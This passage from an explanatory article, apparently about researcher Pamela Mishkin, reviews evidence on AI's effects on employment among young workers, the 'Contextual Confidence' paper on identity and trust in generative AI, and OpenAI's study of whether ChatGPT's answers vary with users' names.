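Economists have since used the scores to see whether employment has changed more in exposed occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) matched GPT-4's beta scores with records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, and the August 2026 version includes data through June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

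They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group by about 4%.

By contrast, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the others. In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Firms hired fewer young workers, and the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell, so the shortfall does not mean that 19% of them became unemployed. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

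The Stanford team repeated the comparison with data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude and found much the same pattern. This eases the concern about OpenAI rating its own technology, although the usage data also come from an AI company. The Claude data also separate uses in which the model does the task from uses in which it helps a person do it, a distinction that exposure scores cannot capture. Among the youngest workers, employment fell in occupations where Claude often did the task and was flat or rising where it often helped a person do it, so employment could move in opposite directions in two occupations with the same beta score.

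Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better. In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that interest rates were a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. Their August results support this. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and 17.8 points lower after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

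The effect of AI is harder to separate from differences in education. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9.1 points, and adding interest rates and remote work cut it to 8.0, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. *GPTs are GPTs* gives a reason to expect this, since its scores are much higher for jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree than for those that need only a high school diploma. A few bad years for graduates would therefore look a lot like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that AI may well work through education, because models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach, and that they see a similar gap in jobs that need no degree. They still call their results descriptive and acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

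### Evidence from the wider labour market

Studies of unemployment in exposed occupations disagree. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose 2025 study Brookings describes, found that unemployment had risen less among workers in these occupations. By November 2026, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that it had risen more, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs faster, which fits the slower hiring in the payroll data.

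The two latest studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates of the most exposed majors started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Both could be right, because Fairlie and Wu mostly compared recent graduates as a whole, which would make problems in a few majors harder to detect, and because graduates who take worse jobs don't count as unemployed.

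Other results suggest that exposure alone is a poor guide to who gains and who loses. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, attributes the difference in job growth largely to workers without a bachelor's degree. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims. Equitable Growth reports that claims rose among highly exposed workers who were well educated or who worked in San Francisco or in technology, though the tracker's creators say that other changes in the economy could be responsible.

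The Budget Lab at Yale has repeatedly found evidence against a large effect. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, used OpenAI's exposure scores and Anthropic's usage data to look for changes in the kinds of jobs Americans hold. In early 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted the lab's finding of "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

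The Yale and Stanford results conflict less than they appear to, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Even a 19% shortfall among those in exposed occupations barely changes the total. Kaymak's finding on unemployment is harder to reconcile with Yale's. They may differ partly because one study ranks occupations by what AI could do and the other by how much people use it, and those rankings differ greatly for clerical work.

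## Later papers on trust and fairness, and the present role

In October 2023, seven months after *GPTs are GPTs*, Mishkin published *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* with Shrey Jain, who worked at Microsoft Research, and Zoë Hitzig, who listed both the Harvard Society of Fellows and OpenAI as affiliations. They examined how generative AI affects trust between people, and asked how people can keep communicating well when software can imitate anyone's writing, voice or face. A year later, Mishkin and nine co-authors published a study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names.

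### What contextual confidence means

The context of a message is who sent it, why, where, when and how. People have contextual confidence when they can identify a message's real context and can protect what they say from reuse outside that context. Both are fairly easy face to face. Each person can see who the other is, and if one of them repeats the conversation later, listeners know the account is second-hand. An email is easier to fake, and anyone who receives it can forward the exact words.

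The second half of the idea draws on "contextual integrity", a theory of privacy under which information is private if it is shared only as the norms of its original setting allow. Jain and colleagues added the first half because they thought neither half was much use alone, since people can't agree on rules for protecting a context they can't recognise. They also preferred truthfulness to truth as the standard for communication. A journalist can honestly report something that turns out to be false the next day, and a system that only checks facts would treat that report much like a lie.

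Generative models make context harder to identify because people can use them to impersonate an individual, pass as a member of a cultural group, or swap a hospital-approved model for a fraudulent one. One person can also use them to fake a grassroots campaign. The paper cites an experiment in which state legislators could not tell AI-written emails from human-written ones.

Protection starts to fail during a model's training. Most people who posted text and photographs over the past two decades did not expect companies to train models on them. A trained model may leak personal details or let someone infer them, and it is hard to tell where its training data came from. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's own speech recognition model, Whisper, which was trained on thousands of hours of Maori speech. Indigenous activists worried that outsiders would use it to distort or appropriate their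 culture.

The paper proposes sixteen responses. "Containment" strategies are meant to restore context where the internet has already weakened it, and "mobilization" strategies are meant to set better norms before new uses of AI become common.

| | Identifying context | Protecting context |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Signed records of a file's origin; crowd-sourced notes; official digital identities; identities that social groups vouch for | Usage rules; limits on message volume; safer prompts and interfaces; deniable or disappearing messages |
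| Mobilization | Watermarks; proof of which model is running; relational passwords; identity systems that resist collusion | Training for a particular context; proof of what data went into a model; data cooperatives; secure data sharing |

The two groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. The paper's text classifies deniable messages as containment and proof of training data as mobilization, but its summary table reverses them.

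### A cloned voice on the phone

Jain and colleagues suggest guarding against AI voice scams with a "relational password", a word, question or routine that two people draw from their shared history. If a scammer fakes the caller ID and clones a child's voice to ask a parent for money urgently, the parent might ask for the name of the child's third-grade teacher. This needs no new technology and works whichever model the scammer used.

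It has problems too. A fixed password is easy to remember, but a hacker may find it if the family has stored it digitally. A question made up on the spot is harder to steal, but a frightened child may not remember the answer. The teacher's name is also a rather weak example, since it could appear on a school website or in an old post. An obscure family joke would be safer. The parent also has to become suspicious first, which an urgent call discourages.

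The paper's other ways of identifying context help less here:

- **Watermarking** puts a hidden pattern in a model's output for software to detect. Somebody would have to run the detector during the call, and a scammer could simply choose a model that adds no watermark.
- **Content provenance** attaches a signed history to a file, showing who made it and who changed it. That suits a published photograph or video much better than a live call.
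- **Digital identity** could attach a verified name to a call and so expose the fake caller ID. But a child in real trouble might borrow a stranger's phone, so a missing name wouldn't prove fraud. A central issuer of identities could also track people, a concern the authors raise about India's Aadhaar system.

The scam also depends on a failure of protection, because the scammer needed a recording of the child's voice that was probably meant for somebody else. A company selling voice cloning could forbid this use, but the authors concede that such rules are hard or impossible to enforce on models that anyone can download. Several of their other strategies have the same weakness.

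In their extended example, a chief executive trains a model of herself to attend meetings and answer employees' questions. They recommend that staff pass a comprehension test before using it, that the company regularly prove the model is the genuine one, and that every outgoing message disclose the model's involvement. For off-the-record conversations, they suggest deniable messages, a cryptographic method that lets the recipient confirm who sent a message but not prove it to anyone else.

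This is sensible advice, but the example makes the framework look more distinctive than it is. The authors compare it with treating privacy as control over personal data, which leads mainly to removing sensitive material, and with fact-checking, which leads to constant review of the model's answers. A reviewer who already accepted contextual integrity would probably have made some of the same recommendations.

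Jain and colleagues did not test their strategies for the paper. They call for studies with real users, partly because earlier research found that verification badges and fact-checking tools can backfire. They also say that the strategies mostly set norms and do little to enforce them. For instance, a video call app can tell participants that someone is recording, but this does not stop a participant from misusing the recording.

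### Testing whether a name changes the answer

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness toward the person using a chatbot. Most research on fairness in AI concerns the people a system judges, such as job applicants or borrowers, but the paper focused on users because people probably use a chatbot to write their own CV more often than to screen other people's. Mishkin is listed sixth on the paper, and its lead author, Tyna Eloundou, was also her co-author on the labour-market paper.

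ChatGPT can get a user's name from Memory, a feature that stores details for later chats, or from Custom Instructions, a profile that the user writes. At the time, it had access to a name in about 15% of users' chats. This made it possible to send the same request with different stored names and compare the answers. Social scientists have long run similar experiments with job applications. In a 2004 study, applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black-sounding names.

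The researchers used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer could change what the user wrote next. They then had GPT-4o compare the answers in pairs. They gave it the request and both answers, but not which group each answer went with. They asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to the woman. They hid the groups because an earlier version of the test had labelled almost any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. They also ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time.

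A chatbot can give different answers to the same request by chance, so a single pair of answers proves little. One request in the study asked about projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time, regardless of the user's name, the woman will get education and the man engineering in 25% of pairs, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse will happen in another 25%. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero here because the name has no effect.

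Suppose women get the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%. The stereotyped pairing then occurs in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and the reverse in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so the net rate is 20%.

### What the study found

The study covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and compared two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Its private data was 1.1 million English requests from paying ChatGPT users, with personal details removed. The researchers sorted requests into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as education, employment and travel. Only about 30% fitted any task, so the researchers also tested a random sample of all chats.

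They found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. On the random sample, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rates were higher for open-ended requests, especially "write a story", where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models averaged below 1% on every task.

These rates are low, but an average over all chats hides the tasks where a name matters most. Across tasks, rates were roughly twice as high when ChatGPT stored the name through Memory as when it used Custom Instructions. Outside researchers can use the paper's published instructions to repeat the test with Custom Instructions, but they cannot fully reproduce Memory through OpenAI's API. An outside test could therefore find less bias than ChatGPT users with Memory turned on would encounter.

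The researchers compared four models after the initial text-prediction stage of training and again after reinforcement learning, the method that Mishkin and others had described in the InstructGPT paper. On a selection of tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were about a fifth as common in the finished models. In one example, the question was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's response was about adults and infants when the user was named "Melissa", and about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was named "Anthony". The finished model gave both users the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

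Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. But the racial results are less certain, because GPT-4o's judgments matched people's less closely on race.

### How far to trust the rater

The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgement by showing a varied group of paid raters pairs of answers to public requests. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The last column shows how often GPT-4o's rating and the average human rating pointed in the same direction.

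| What they rated | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |

The gender results look reliable, at least as a measure of what an average person would call a harmful stereotype, but the Hispanic–White results don't. The last column understates agreement when most scores are close to zero, because a tiny difference can change the direction, but the correlation for the Hispanic–White results is also weak.

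Eloundou and colleagues also tried models from other companies as raters and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better. That conclusion is fair for gender, but for Hispanic–White comparisons, the largest Llama model they tried, from Meta, reached a correlation of 0.69, about twice GPT-4o's. Using different raters for different groups might have improved the study.

The last two rows of the table come from another part of the work, in which the researchers used GPT-4o to look for any consistent difference between groups, harmful or not. GPT-4o judged that answers written for female names used simpler language in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it judged the answer written for a female name more likely to use female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of comparisons. The researchers call these results a proof of concept, since people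 might not notice the differences or might disagree about them.

The method also misses bias linked to a user's spelling, dialect or choice of topic, because it changes only the name. These may affect an answer more than a name does. The authors cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less education. Their study used only English text, took its names largely from American sources, and left out age, class and other genders. It also could not show what happened to people after they read the answers.

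Later, *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested how well models reasoned about emotions when they had a description of the user in memory. The questions were about other people's situations, and experts had agreed on the answers, so the user's identity should not have mattered. Scores still varied with the stored profile, in ways that favoured privileged users over disadvantaged ones. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding of equal quality, because a full profile contains much more information than a first name and the tasks were different. But it suggests that a chatbot could answer equally well regardless of the user's name and still give some users worse answers when it has more details about them.

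### Evidence of Mishkin's present role

The 2023 paper on contextual confidence gives OpenAI as Mishkin's affiliation, so she was still connected with the company that October. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, dated 16 October 2024, also names her as an author. It describes OpenAI's own models and private user data but does not list individual affiliations. She is also named as an author on OpenAI's 2024 paper about external red teaming. The two 2024 papers are good evidence that she contributed to OpenAI's research published that year, but weaker evidence that she was employed there on any particular date, since people can leave a company before their work comes out.

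The bibliography *Pamela Mishkin* stops at 2023 and omits both 2024 papers, so readers could wrongly conclude that she left or stopped publishing in 2023.

Lists of credits don't settle the question either. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) cites *GPTs are GPTs* but does not name Mishkin among its contributors. It also thanks every OpenAI employee it does not list, so her absence is little evidence that she had left. Mishkin is also absent from the contributors to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download. She may have left by then or been working on something else.

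The only direct statement of Mishkin's present role is on her personal page, where she writes "Currently: @OpenAI" and describes an interest in making language models safe and fair. The page is undated and she could have written it years ago, so her position as of December 2026 is unconfirmed.

Allison Fine Mishkin, who leads youth policy at OpenAI, is a different person from Pamela Mishkin. SNF Nostos' *Allison Mishkin* gives her title as Youth Safety Lead, and FOSI's *Dr. Allison Fine Mishkin* calls her Head of Child Development. She has a doctorate from Oxford in technology and child development, and previously led the Kids & Families product policy team at Google. Pamela Mishkin also lists past work at Google, but in software, and her graduate degree is from Cambridge.
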